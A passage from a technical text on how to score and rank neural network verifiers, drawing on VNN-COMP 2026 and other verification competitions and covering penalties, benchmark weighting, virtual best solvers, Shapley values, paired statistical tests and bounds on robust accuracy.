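PyRAT, which came third, had 1,813.6 points. The floor limited NeuralSAT's loss on safeNLP. The first 64 penalties would have left it with 30 points, the 65th took the total below zero, and the other 21 had no effect.

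These 86 answers may differ in severity, because the organisers' count of penalties combines wrong answers with "unsafe" answers that lack a valid counterexample. A false "safe" would be a serious fault in the verifier, but a bad counterexample for a property that really is violated may only reflect a rounding error in the saved file.

Ladner and colleagues list results for individual instances. Among the safeNLP properties numbered 2 to 190, NeuralSAT has 17 penalties, all on properties that other tools refuted. The published tables don't show whether NeuralSAT wrongly returned "safe" or returned "unsafe" with an input that failed the check.

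A comparison with the previous year makes rejected counterexamples a more likely explanation. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit for NeuralSAT, so its code apparently stayed the same. The organisers, however, changed how they check counterexamples and stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. In 2025, NeuralSAT had only five wrong answers on the whole regular track under the zero-tolerance rule, so it had at most five on safeNLP. If NeuralSAT's search often ends at the edge of the input set, rounding could push many of its inputs just outside.

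This evidence is circumstantial because the two editions used different selections of safeNLP properties, and the commit in the 2026 report may be left over from the year before. Checking the word that NeuralSAT printed for each of the 86 instances would settle the question.

If the explanation is right, NeuralSAT lost the same 150 points for a slightly misplaced input as it would have for a false proof. A false proof is worse for users because it is much harder to detect. An evaluator could therefore give zero points for a counterexample that fails the check and keep the large deduction for "safe" answers that a valid counterexample refutes. A small deduction for bad counterexamples may still be useful, because otherwise a tool could print "unsafe" with a random input whenever it was about to time out. One or two points would be enough to remove that incentive.

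### Proofs and refutations in other competitions

SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, gives proofs and refutations different values. Its long-standing scheme compares with VNN-COMP's as follows:

| | VNN-COMP 2026 | SV-COMP |
|---|---|---|
| correct proof | 10 | 2 |
| correct refutation | 10 | 1 |
| unknown or timeout | 0 | 0 |
| false proof | −150 | −32 |
| false refutation | −150 | −16 |
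| confidence needed for a proof | 93.75% | 94.1% |
| confidence needed for a refutation | 93.75% | 94.1% |

SV-COMP deducts twice as many points for a false proof as for a false alarm, but it also awards twice as many for a correct proof as for a correctly reported violation. The confidence needed is therefore the same for both kinds of answer, because 32/34 equals 16/17.

SV-COMP generally gives points only if a separate validator program confirms the verifier's witness. For a violation, the witness describes a path to the error, and for a proof, it contains facts that help reconstruct the argument. A correct answer with an unconfirmed witness scores zero. Under this rule, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP in VNN-COMP if its penalised answers were correct verdicts with faulty counterexamples.

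Validation has its own time limit, so a correct proof may fail to score because the validator was too slow. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), the report on the latest edition, describes a cut from 15 minutes to five in the processor time allowed for checking a proof's witness. A verifier whose witnesses take ten minutes to check could now lose points even if its results stay the same.

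The main argument for giving proofs more points is that they are harder. This seems true of neural networks too, since SuperSimple came much closer to the winner on counterexamples than on proofs. Double points for proofs would also change the order of some tools. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances and NeuralSAT 2,637, but NeuralSAT proved more properties. With two points per proof and one per refutation, NeuralSAT would have 4,276 points and PyRAT 4,265, before any deductions.

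A harder result is not always more useful, however. A developer who is still training a network may learn more from a counterexample than from a proof, because the counterexample shows what to fix, whereas a certification authority needs the proof. No single ratio of points between the two results suits both users, so separate rankings are more informative.

SV-COMP publishes such rankings alongside the combined one. In one set of results for C programs, the top three were:

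| Place | All answers | Proofs | Refutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UAutomizer | UAutomizer | Symbiotic |
| 2 | CPAchecker | Goblint | CPAchecker |
| 3 | Symbiotic | Mopsa | UAutomizer |

Goblint and Mopsa, two analysers that work by over-approximation, came second and third for proofs but were not in the top three overall. Someone who only needed proofs would have missed both by looking at the overall top three.

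SMT-COMP, a yearly contest for SMT solvers such as CVC4 and Z3, is stricter about errors. It has traditionally ranked solvers in each division by the number of wrong answers, then by the number of correct ones, and then by time. A solver with one error therefore ranks below every solver with none, however many problems it solved. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to an infinite deduction and a required confidence of 100 per cent.

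SMT-COMP's order would have changed VNN-COMP's results considerably. On ACAS Xu in 2026, nnenum solved 183 of the 186 instances, received one penalty, and came eighth with a score of 90.3. SMT-COMP's order would have put it behind SuperSimple, which solved 92 instances and had no penalties, and behind any program that always printed "unknown". On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN would have dropped from second place to sixth, behind tools that solved between 11 and 53 of the 60 instances.

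Ranking by errors first makes sense when a solver's answers are used in a larger proof, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. It works less well when rounding can decide whether an answer is wrong. In 2025, PyRAT had no errors under the zero-tolerance rule and two under the other rule, so under SMT-COMP's order its place could have depended on a tolerance of one part in a million. An evaluator who ranks by errors first should count only clear ones, such as a "safe" answer refuted by a counterexample that violates the property by a wide margin.

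### Whether "unknown" should score differently from a timeout

All three competitions give the same credit for "unknown" and a timeout, so a tool gets no extra credit for stopping early. But an early "unknown" is more useful than a timeout, because the user can try another verifier sooner. Early stopping also saves money. Ladner and colleagues mention the high cost of running every submission on rented machines. If all 13 tools had used their full time limits in 2026, the runs would have taken about 1,900 machine hours.

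The argument against scoring timeouts and "unknown" results differently is that developers control which one their tool reports. If tools lost one point for a timeout and none for an "unknown", developers would add a timer that prints "unknown" a second before the cutoff, and timeouts would disappear from the results without any tool becoming faster. A small script around the tool could turn crashes into "unknown" in the same way. The labels would then be less useful for finding out why runs fail.

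Rewarding "unknown" would be worse. On Traffic Signs Recognition, which has 45 instances, PyRAT solved one in 2026 and earned ten points. If each "unknown" were worth one point, a program that always printed "unknown" would earn 45. To keep up, PyRAT would need to abandon its remaining runs and report "unknown", even if some were close to an answer.

Unknown results and timeouts provide no information about the network, so both should receive zero points if the score is meant to measure how much information a tool provides.

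An evaluator who wants to reward early stopping can charge for the time a run takes, whatever word the tool prints at the end. Tools A, B and C from the invented example used 220, 192 and 24.4 seconds in total on the same ten instances, and solved eight, ten and six of them. If an answer is worth v seconds of machine time, their net values are

$$A: 8v - 220 \qquad B: 10v - 192 \qquad C: 6v - 24.4$$

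B is always better than A because it solved more in less time. C is better than B if v, the value of an answer, is below 41.9 seconds, because C's four quick failures took almost no time. If an answer is worth more than that, B is better because its four extra answers justify the time it spent on them. The score can also include a deduction for wrong answers, measured in seconds.

This calculation gives C credit for stopping early without relying on the label "unknown". A tool that waits until just before the cutoff to print "unknown" loses points for the whole wait, while a program that prints it immediately scores close to zero. The evaluator chooses the time penalty and should therefore publish it with the total running time and the number of answers, so that readers can recalculate the scores with a different penalty.

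## Combining results over many benchmarks and tools

To rank tools overall, an evaluator has to combine their scores from each benchmark, and the ranking can depend on the method used. Ladner and colleagues report that in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, Bright solved 2,048 instances and NNV solved 1,991, but NNV came fifth with 1,149.5 points and Bright came seventh with 1,000.5.

### Four totals for two tools

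The table compares these totals with two others, calculated from the published scores.

| Way of combining | Bright | NNV | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| instances solved, of 3,373 | 2,048 | 1,991 | How many of exactly these instances does the tool decide? |
| sum of scores on all 24 benchmarks | 1,000.5 | 1,149.5 | How well does one tool cope with many kinds of problem, if an unsupported kind counts as a failure? |
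| average score per benchmark entered | 91.0 (11) | 60.5 (19) | How close does the tool come to the best one on the problems its team chose? |
| sum of scores on the 11 benchmarks they share | 1,000.5 | 810.7 | Which tool is better on problems that both can handle? |

Bright scored higher than NNV on ten of the 11 shared benchmarks and tied on the other, LinearizeNN. It solved 254 more instances than NNV across those 11. NNV solved 197 instances on eight benchmarks that Bright's team did not enter, so Bright still solved more in total. But NNV had the higher total score, because those 197 instances earned it 338.8 points, while Bright's 254 extra instances were worth only 189.8.

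The average per benchmark entered is the easiest of the four to manipulate. If Bright's team had entered only LinearizeNN, MetaRoom and SAT ReLU, its average would have been 100. NNV's average is also too high, because the organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if the tool timed out on every instance. NNV's developers list VGGNet16 among their benchmarks, but NNV does not appear in the results for it. If NNV attempted all 24 benchmarks, its average over them was 47.9.

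Counting unsupported benchmarks as zero suits a user who needs one tool for many types of network. For someone who only has convolutional ReLU networks, these zeros are irrelevant, and the benchmarks that all the tools support are a better guide. An evaluator can serve both users by grouping instances according to the features they require and reporting a result for each group. A group that a tool does not support is then labeled "unsupported" instead of being hidden in an average.

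### How much each instance weighs

The two rankings also differ because of safeNLP, which supplies almost a third of the instances but is only one of the 24 benchmarks. In the instance count, safeNLP makes up 46 per cent of Bright's total and 45 per cent of NNV's. In the sum of scores, each safeNLP instance is worth less than 0.1 points, while each of the 12 Cersyve instances is worth 8.3, or 90 times as much. NNV earned as many points from its five answers on Cersyve as it would have from 450 answers on safeNLP.

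safeNLP affects the order of other tools too. PyRAT solved 42 more instances than NeuralSAT in total, but it solved 84 more on safeNLP alone. On the other 23 benchmarks together, NeuralSAT was ahead by 42.

Giving every benchmark the same weight makes the result depend on how proposers divide their problems. A proposer who split a benchmark in two would double its influence. Similar benchmarks can have the same effect. For example, Relusplitter takes some of its networks from ACAS Xu, and two benchmarks in the competition's extended track are built on ACAS Xu, so a method that suits these small networks can earn points several times.

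The participants' votes also affect the rankings. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and the other benchmarks with at least one vote form the extended track, which has its own ranking. If the organisers added the two tracks together, n2v would have 1,162.5 points and overtake Bright, which has no points in the extended track.

The Model Checking Contest (2026), a yearly competition for tools that verify concurrent systems, compromises between weighting every instance equally and weighting every benchmark equally. Some of its models come in many sizes and others in only one. The organisers scale the scores so that the model with the most instances counts at most twice as much as a model with one instance. They also keep some models secret until the teams have submitted their tools, and give these "surprise" models half the total weight of the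 known ones. A similar rule for verifiers would reward tools that work on problems their developers have not seen.

No set of benchmark weights is neutral. If evaluators know what their readers want to verify, they can choose weights to match. Otherwise, they should publish the results for each benchmark so that readers can apply their own weights.

### When a third tool changes the order

Because VNN-COMP scores every tool relative to the best one, a single entry can change all the other tools' scores. For example, ACT gave 200 answers on the vision transformers, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs scored 61.5 instead of 100. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN's overall lead over Vibecheck would have grown from 65.4 points to 69.2, but the ranking would have stayed the same.

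In other cases, a third tool can reverse the order of two others. Suppose neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck had entered, and every other tool had earned the same points as before:

| | Bright | n2v |
|---|---|---|
| published score | 1,000.5 | 984.5 |
| score without α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck | 1,046 | 1,064 |
| sum of percentages solved | 960 | 954 |

Half of n2v's gain comes from SoundnessBench, where it solved 14 of the 60 instances. These answers scored 26.4 because the best tool had 530 points, but they would have scored 66.7 if the best tool had been PyRAT, with 210. Dividing each result by the number of instances in the benchmark, as in the last row, keeps Bright slightly ahead whichever other tools take part.

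A high score may also depend on answers that no other tool has confirmed. Since α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the vision transformer properties, at most 77 of the properties ACT proved were proved by no other tool. The Model Checking Contest counts an answer from a single tool only if that tool has a confidence rate of at least 0.997, and otherwise treats the answer as unknown rather than wrong. The rate is based on how often the tool matches answers on which a majority and at least three tools agree. An evaluator of verifiers could publish scores with and without unconfirmed answers. On the vision transformer benchmark, leaving them out would put α,β-CROWN's score between 61.5 and 100, depending on how many of the 77 properties another tool also proved.

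### Separate columns for safe and unsafe answers

Two tools with similar totals may be good at different tasks. The table gives the number of each kind of answer in the regular track, with the tool's place among the 13 entrants in brackets.

| Tool | Unsafe | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 (1) | 1,982 (1) | 3,164 (1) |
| PyRAT | 1,093 (3) | 1,586 (4) | 2,679 (3) |
| n2v | 1,045 (4) | 632 (10) | 1,677 (8) |
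| SuperSimple | 1,007 (6) | 544 (11) | 1,551 (10) |
| NeuralSAT | 998 (7) | 1,639 (3) | 2,637 (4) |
| NNV | 963 (8) | 1,028 (5) | 1,991 (6) |

n2v came fourth for counterexamples and tenth for proofs, so its eighth place overall describes neither ability well. Its proofs would suit few users who need a certificate, but it found 88 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner.

Benchmark scores also don't show whether a tool proved properties or found counterexamples. On SAT ReLU, which has 50 safe and 50 unsafe instances, n2v and NNV each scored 50 by finding every counterexample and proving nothing. A tool that solved half of each kind would have the same score. No tool proved any property on Traffic Signs Recognition, and no tool refuted one on the vision transformers. These two benchmarks therefore measure different skills, although they have equal weight.

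The two columns should also be split by benchmark, because 56 per cent of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples come from safeNLP. Without safeNLP, n2v drops to fifth for unsafe answers, behind NeuralSAT.

König and colleagues repeated their analysis of robustness verifiers with only "safe" answers counted as solved. They did this because several of the verifiers search for counterexamples mainly so they can stop early, and because researchers estimate a network's robustness from its share of safe properties. This changed the comparison considerably on networks that classify colour photographs, where most properties were unsafe. The verifier MN-BaB had looked competitive, but it no longer added anything to what the other tools could prove.

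### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

The study by König and colleagues shows how much the networks tested can affect which tool leads. They tested eight complete verifiers that had either finished in the top five of VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022 or worked with DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into the formats of different tools. Five of the verifiers ran on one processor core with 3 GB of memory, and three used a graphics processor. All ran with their default settings.

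Of the 79 networks, all taken from earlier research, 41 were for handwritten digits and 38 for colour photographs. Each had 100 robustness properties, which allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.012. The cutoff was 3,600 seconds, and each timeout was counted as taking that long. The table shows the results for the ReLU networks without pooling layers, which have 2,500 properties for each type of image.

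| Verifier | Processor | Solved, digits | Solved, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | graphics | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | graphics | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | graphics | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | ordinary | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | ordinary | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | ordinary | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | ordinary | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | ordinary | 358 | 307 |

No verifier was best throughout. β-CROWN, an early form of the tool that won in 2026, led on the digits, and BaDNB led on the photographs. Among the tools that ran only on CPUs, VeriNet led on the digits and Neurify on the photographs. The ranking also depended on the size of the permitted change. When König and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine sizes between 0.004 and 0.04, Marabou did much worse on the digits than most of the other CPU tools when the changes were small, but matched or beat them when the changes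 were large.

Many of these differences reflect software support more than the strength of the methods. BaDNB did badly on the digits largely because it did not support some of the networks or stopped with unexplained errors. Neurify accepts only images stored with two or four dimensions, and most of the digit properties it failed to solve belonged to networks trained on images stored with three dimensions.

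König and colleagues also compared all eight tools at equal cost. A suitable cloud machine with a graphics processor cost 46.9 times as much per hour as an ordinary one, so they cut the time limit for the three graphics-processor tools by that factor, to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the digit properties, only two fewer than before. But Marabou solved some properties that no other tool solved within the same budget. On digit networks with the activation function tanh, VeriNet solved 556 properties, compared with 319 for β-CROWN.

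König and colleagues got a different result when they analysed the VNN-COMP 2022 data in the same way, with β-CROWN ahead of the other GPU-based tools almost everywhere. They think this is mainly because the competition's robustness benchmarks covered only 17 networks. Tuning may also have contributed.

### The virtual best solver

If tools solve different instances, a user may want to run several of them. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical tool that solves every instance that at least one of the compared tools solves, in the time of the fastest. In König and colleagues' study, the virtual best of the five CPU tools solved 1,913 digit properties, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone.

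Based on the published totals for the 2026 regular track, the virtual best solver solved at least 3,242 instances, 78 more than α,β-CROWN. This lower bound is the sum of the highest numbers of safe and unsafe answers on each benchmark, leaving out SobolBox because it does not prove its "safe" answers. Of the 78 additional answers, 77 are ACT's on the vision transformers and one is a counterexample that Vibecheck found on TinyImageNet. The virtual best solver's true total may be higher, because two tools with the same total can solve different instances.

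The virtual best solver includes every false answer that the evaluator missed. On cGAN, SobolBox received credit for nine "safe" answers, while no other tool had more than eight. Including SobolBox would raise the bound by one instance based on an answer without a proof. The virtual best solver also benefits from luck, since it always takes the fastest of several runs.

The nearest real equivalent to the virtual best, an imagined tool that no user can run, is a parallel portfolio. It starts several verifiers on the same instance and stops when one solves it, but the verifiers have to share the computing time. König and colleagues estimated how many properties two tools would solve with 1,800 seconds each, compared with one tool given 3,600 seconds. VeriNet and nnenum would solve 1,817 digit properties, 18 more than VeriNet alone. Neurify and VeriNet would solve 963 photograph properties,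 48 more than Neurify alone and only nine fewer than the virtual best of all five tools.

Spek (2023), in *Auto-Verify*, built a framework for running portfolios of neural network verifiers, using four tools. At best, the portfolio was 1.5 times as fast overall as a single tool and reduced the number of timeouts by a factor of 1.12. These gains are useful but modest. Tuning the tools automatically added no meaningful improvement.

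### Dividing the credit between tools

An evaluator can use the virtual best solver to measure what each tool contributes. Write V for the set of compared tools and s(V) for the number of instances that at least one of them solves. The marginal contribution of tool v is the number of instances that would be lost without it:

$$\text{MC}_v = s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\})$$

Suppose tool P solves instances 1 to 6 of ten, and tool Q solves instances 5 to 9. Together they solve nine. Without P, instances 1 to 4 would go unsolved, so P's marginal contribution is 4. Without Q, instances 7 to 9 would go unsolved, so Q's is 3. Neither tool gets credit for instances 5 and 6, which both solve.

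The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides up the credit for these instances as well. Imagine adding the tools to a portfolio one at a time and crediting each with the instances it adds. The Shapley value is a tool's average credit over all possible orders. For n tools,

$$\varphi_v = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[s(B_\pi \cup \{v\}) - s(B_\pi)\right]$$

where π runs through the orders and B_π is the set of tools that come before v. If P joins first, it adds six instances, and if it joins after Q, it adds four, so its value is 5. Q adds five or three, so its value is 4. The two values add up to nine, the number of instances solved.

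When the score is a count of solved instances, a shortcut is to split one point per instance equally among the tools that solved it. P gets one point for each of instances 1 to 4 and half a point for each of instances 5 and 6, which again makes 5.

Both measures change when somebody adds a similar tool. Suppose a copy of P enters under another name:

| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
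|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0 | 2.67 |
| copy of P | 6 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 3.67 |

P's marginal contribution drops to zero because its copy solves the same instances. P's Shapley value drops less, but it is now below Q's even though P still solves more instances than Q. An evaluator should therefore avoid including several versions of one tool in this calculation.

β-CROWN solved 2,247 of the 2,308 digit properties that at least one of the three GPU-based tools solved, more than either of the other two. Its marginal contribution was still zero, because each property it solved was also solved by MN-BaB or BaDNB. Its share of the total Shapley value was 42 per cent, the largest of the three.

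König and colleagues report each tool's marginal contribution as a share of the sum of all the tools' marginal contributions, which can make small numbers look large. Neurify had the highest share among the CPU tools on the digits, at 25 per cent, and they describe the properties that only it could solve as a sizeable fraction. But VeriNet and nnenum together solved at least 1,817 of the 1,913 solvable properties, so the other three tools could add at most 96. Based on the published shares, Neurify added fewer than 40 of these, out of 2,500 properties in total. Reporting the number of properties would avoid the confusion.

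### Paired comparisons

A lead of a few instances may be due to chance. Because all the tools attempt the same instances, an evaluator can compare two tools instance by instance, which removes most of the variation in difficulty. Before looking at the results, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a win:

- If only one tool solves the instance, it wins, and the other tool's timeout, crash or "unknown" counts as a loss.
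- If neither solves it, the result is a tie, even if one tool gave up sooner.
- If both solve it, the faster tool wins when speed matters. Otherwise the result is a tie.

The discussion of cactus plots gave running times for ten instances from the paper by Khedr and colleagues. Those instances show how much the last rule matters. The percentages come from a sign test, and each is the probability of a result at least as one-sided as the one observed if the two tools were equally likely to win every instance that is not a tie.

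| Pair | Wins when speed counts | Chance | Wins when only answers count | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify against PEREGRiNN | 8 to 2 | 11% | 0 to 2 | 50% |
| Neurify against nnenum | 7 to 1, two ties | 7% | ten ties | none |
| PEREGRiNN against nnenum | 7 to 3 | 34% | 2 to 0 | 50% |

Neurify was faster than PEREGRiNN but answered fewer instances, and ten instances are too few to establish either difference. Tiny differences in time can also distort the test. For example, nnenum's only win over Neurify was by 0.1 seconds. Counting gaps of up to 0.2 seconds as ties makes Neurify the winner by 7 to 0 and lowers the p-value from 7 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

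Comparing tools in pairs by number of wins does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three tools take 1, 2 and 3 seconds on one instance, 2, 3 and 1 on another, and 3, 1 and 2 on a third. The first tool beats the second on two instances, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

When many tools are compared, some differences will look convincing by chance. If all 13 entrants of 2026 were equally good, about four of the 78 pairs would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. An evaluator can choose the important pairs in advance or require stronger evidence from each. The simplest correction is to test each pair at a level of 5 per cent divided by the number of pairs.

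### Resampling networks

The sign test assumes that instances are independent, but properties of the same network tend to succeed or fail together. In König and colleagues' results for the photograph networks, four of the five CPU verifiers each failed on exactly 1,400 of the 2,500 properties because of network structure or unexplained errors. Each network has 100 properties, so these failures probably cover 14 whole networks and amount to something like 14 independent observations.

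Suppose two tools attempt 25 properties on each of four networks. On three networks they solve the same properties. On the fourth, one tool solves 20 and the other solves none because it does not support one of the network's layers. A sign test on the properties gives 20 wins to none, and the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is about two in a million. But the whole difference comes from one network, and another four networks might not contain that layer.

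The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can take this into account. The evaluator draws four networks at random from the four, allowing repeats, and includes all the properties of each network drawn. The evaluator then calculates the difference between the tools and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results shows how uncertain the difference is. In this example, the probability of never drawing the fourth network is

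$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 \approx 0.32$$

so the lead disappears in about a third of the samples. Drawing individual properties instead would almost never produce a sample without a lead.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. If n properties come in groups of m per network, and the correlation between results on the same network is ρ, they are worth about as much as

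$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent properties. König and colleagues had 2,500 digit properties from 25 ReLU networks. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, these would be worth about 120 independent ones. Testing ten properties on each of 250 networks would take the same number of runs but be worth almost 900.

Resampling networks does not work if a benchmark has only one network, as TinyImageNet does for its 200 properties. Every sample would contain the same network, so the uncertainty would appear to be zero. The evaluator would also have no basis for extending the results to other networks. MetaRoom, with 100 properties on 100 networks, is much better for both purposes.

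Conclusions about new kinds of problem should treat each benchmark, rather than each instance, as one observation. In the regular track of 2026, α,β-CROWN scored higher than Vibecheck on nine benchmarks, lower on two and the same on 13. If neither tool were better, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 7 per cent of the time. Traffic Signs Recognition accounts for 38.9 points of the 65.4-point gap between their scores. α,β-CROWN is probably stronger on problems like these, but the evidence is less clear than a count of 3,164 against 3,108 instances might suggest. This test is only a guide, because proposers and voters chose the benchmarks rather than drawing them at random.

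### A model results table

The table below shows the results of three invented tools on 300 instances, with a cutoff of 100 seconds. The instances come from three benchmarks of 200, 80 and 20. Only tool K supports the smallest benchmark.

| | K | L | M | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 120 | 140 | 70 | 160 |
| unsafe, counterexample checked | 60 | 50 | 66 | 74 |
| wrong | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
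| unknown | 0 | 0 | 142 | – |
| timeout | 105 | 80 | 0 | – |
| out of memory or crash | 15 | 10 | 0 | – |
| unsupported | 0 | 20 | 20 | – |
| **all instances** | 300 | 300 | 300 | – |
| solved | 180 | 190 | 136 | 234 |
| solved by no other tool | 19 | 34 | 11 | – |
| Shapley value | 82.5 | 95.0 | 56.5 | – |
| share solved, averaged over three benchmarks | 60% | 47% | 33% | – |
| the same, over supported benchmarks only | 60% | 70% | 49% | – |
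| mean time, with unsolved runs at 100 s | 52.0 s | 44.3 s | 55.6 s | – |

Each tool's outcomes add up to 300, so no instance is missing. The virtual best column has no entries for the failures because different tools may fail on the same instance for different reasons. M's two wrong answers cast doubt on its answers for the 11 instances that only M solved. Without M, the virtual best solver would solve 223 instances.

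A second table compares the tools in pairs. Its last column contains invented intervals of the kind that resampling the networks would produce.

| Pair | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and L | 33 | 43 | −10 | −39 to 17 |
| K and M | 64 | 20 | 44 | 15 to 75 |
| L and M | 79 | 25 | 54 | 20 to 86 |

L solved ten more instances than K, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so a new set of networks could easily reverse their order. For a user who can run only one tool, the supported benchmarks matter more than the totals, because L solves more instances on the benchmarks it supports, but only K supports networks like those in the smallest benchmark. Running both tools would solve 223 of the 300 instances.

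## Reporting a network's robustness when some properties are undecided

Evaluators also use verification results to compare networks, for example to decide which of two image classifiers is more robust. When some properties are undecided, evaluators only partly know how robust each network is, and how they report the undecided properties can change which network looks better.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proven robust. It is easy to confuse with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are robust, whether or not a verifier has proven it. The two are equal only if every robust input has a proof.

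### A lower and an upper bound

Suppose a test set has N inputs. The network classifies S of them correctly and a verifier proves them robust. It also classifies another U correctly, but the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample for these. Then

$$\frac{S}{N} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{S+U}{N}$$

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy, because it counts every undecided input as not robust. Counting them all as robust gives the upper bound. Misclassified inputs count towards neither bound, because the unchanged input is already a counterexample. The lower bound is valid only if the verifier's "safe" answers are correct.

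An attack can reduce the upper bound by finding counterexamples that the verifier missed. If B is the number of inputs that the network misclassifies or for which any method has found a valid counterexample, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{B}{N}$$

If the evaluator has run only an attack, this bound is the accuracy under that attack. With several attacks, an input belongs in B if any of them succeeds, so the combined bound may be lower than the accuracy under the strongest single attack.

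*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) is an early paper that reported both bounds. Its complete verifier had a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The table shows some of the paper's results for handwritten digits, with error rates converted to accuracies. "Trained on bounds" means that the training used proven bounds on the worst case, and "trained on attacks" that it used adversarial examples.

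| Network | Permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, trained on bounds | 0.1 | 88.49% | 69.19% to 85.64% | 312 s |
| convolutional, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% | 136 s |
| fully connected, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 3.7 s |
| convolutional, trained on bounds | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 3.5 s |
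| convolutional, trained on bounds | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 5.1 s |

The verifier decided every image in the last three rows, so the two bounds are equal. The last row shows how much an attack alone can overstate robustness. The attack failed on 60.78 per cent of the images, but almost ten per cent of all the images had counterexamples that it missed.

The bounds in the first row are more than 16 points apart. Tjeng and colleagues mention that an older verifier had proven the network robust on 372 of the images where theirs timed out. The test set has 10,000 images, so adding these proofs raises the lower bound from 69.19 to 72.91 per cent. An evaluator who wants to measure a network should combine the results of every sound tool available.

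### Three pairs of networks

The 60,000 runs of α,β-CROWN behind VNN-COMP's Challenging Certified Training benchmark also provide both bounds for six image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues give the results for each network on 10,000 test images with the 1,000-second cutoff. CNN-7 is a convolutional network that researchers often use to compare training methods, and the wide version has larger layers. A permitted change of 2/255 lets each colour value move by up to two of its 255 steps. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

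| Images, permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
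| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower, but this doesn't show that it is less robust, because the ranges overlap and its upper bound is higher. CNN-7 could be ahead by as much as 12.34 points or behind by as much as 8.57.

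Which network is more robust depends on how many of the properties that timed out hold. If the same share held for both networks, the wide one would be more robust whenever that share exceeded about 74 per cent. The published totals don't rule out a share that high.

The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, so the certified accuracies don't establish which network is more robust there either, but they are better evidence than at 2/255. At 8/255, both networks have almost the same number of timeouts, and CNN-7 is more robust if the same share of each network's timeouts is robust, whatever that share is. On TinyImageNet, the wide network is more robust under the same assumption, because it has more proofs and more timeouts. Chance is a bigger concern for these pairs. Their certified accuracies differ by 0.89 and 0.54 points, and the difference between two independent samples of 10,000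 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires the results for each image.

An evaluator can narrow a wide range without rerunning every timeout. Suppose the evaluator randomly selects 100 of the wide network's 1,433 timeouts at 2/255 and reruns each with a limit of several hours. If the verifier proves 50 robust, finds counterexamples for 10 and leaves 40 undecided, then between 50 and 90 per cent of the sample is robust. Applying that range to all the timeouts gives the network a robust accuracy of about 67.4 to 73.2 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

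### Which images timed out

Adding all the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives the tightest upper bound only if every timeout came from a correctly classified image. Ladner and colleagues do not state that this was the case, but it is very likely. The benchmark's proposer also co-wrote *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), a study of training methods that defines robustness relative to the true label. Under that definition, a verifier can refute the property of a misclassified image by running the network once on the unchanged image.

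The published figures are consistent with the timeouts all being correctly classified images, but they don't prove it. For each network, the sum of certified accuracy and the timeout rate is at least 9.5 points below standard accuracy, and this gap could consist of correctly classified images with counterexamples.

If some misclassified images did time out, the ranges in the table would still contain the true values but would be wider than necessary. The overlap at 8/255 is the most sensitive, because it would disappear if more than 43 of the wide network's 132 timeouts were misclassified images. At 2/255, more than 857 of the 1,433 timeouts would have to be misclassified images. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by first running the network on every unchanged image and recording the predicted label next to the verifier's answer.

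### Why undecided inputs belong in the denominator

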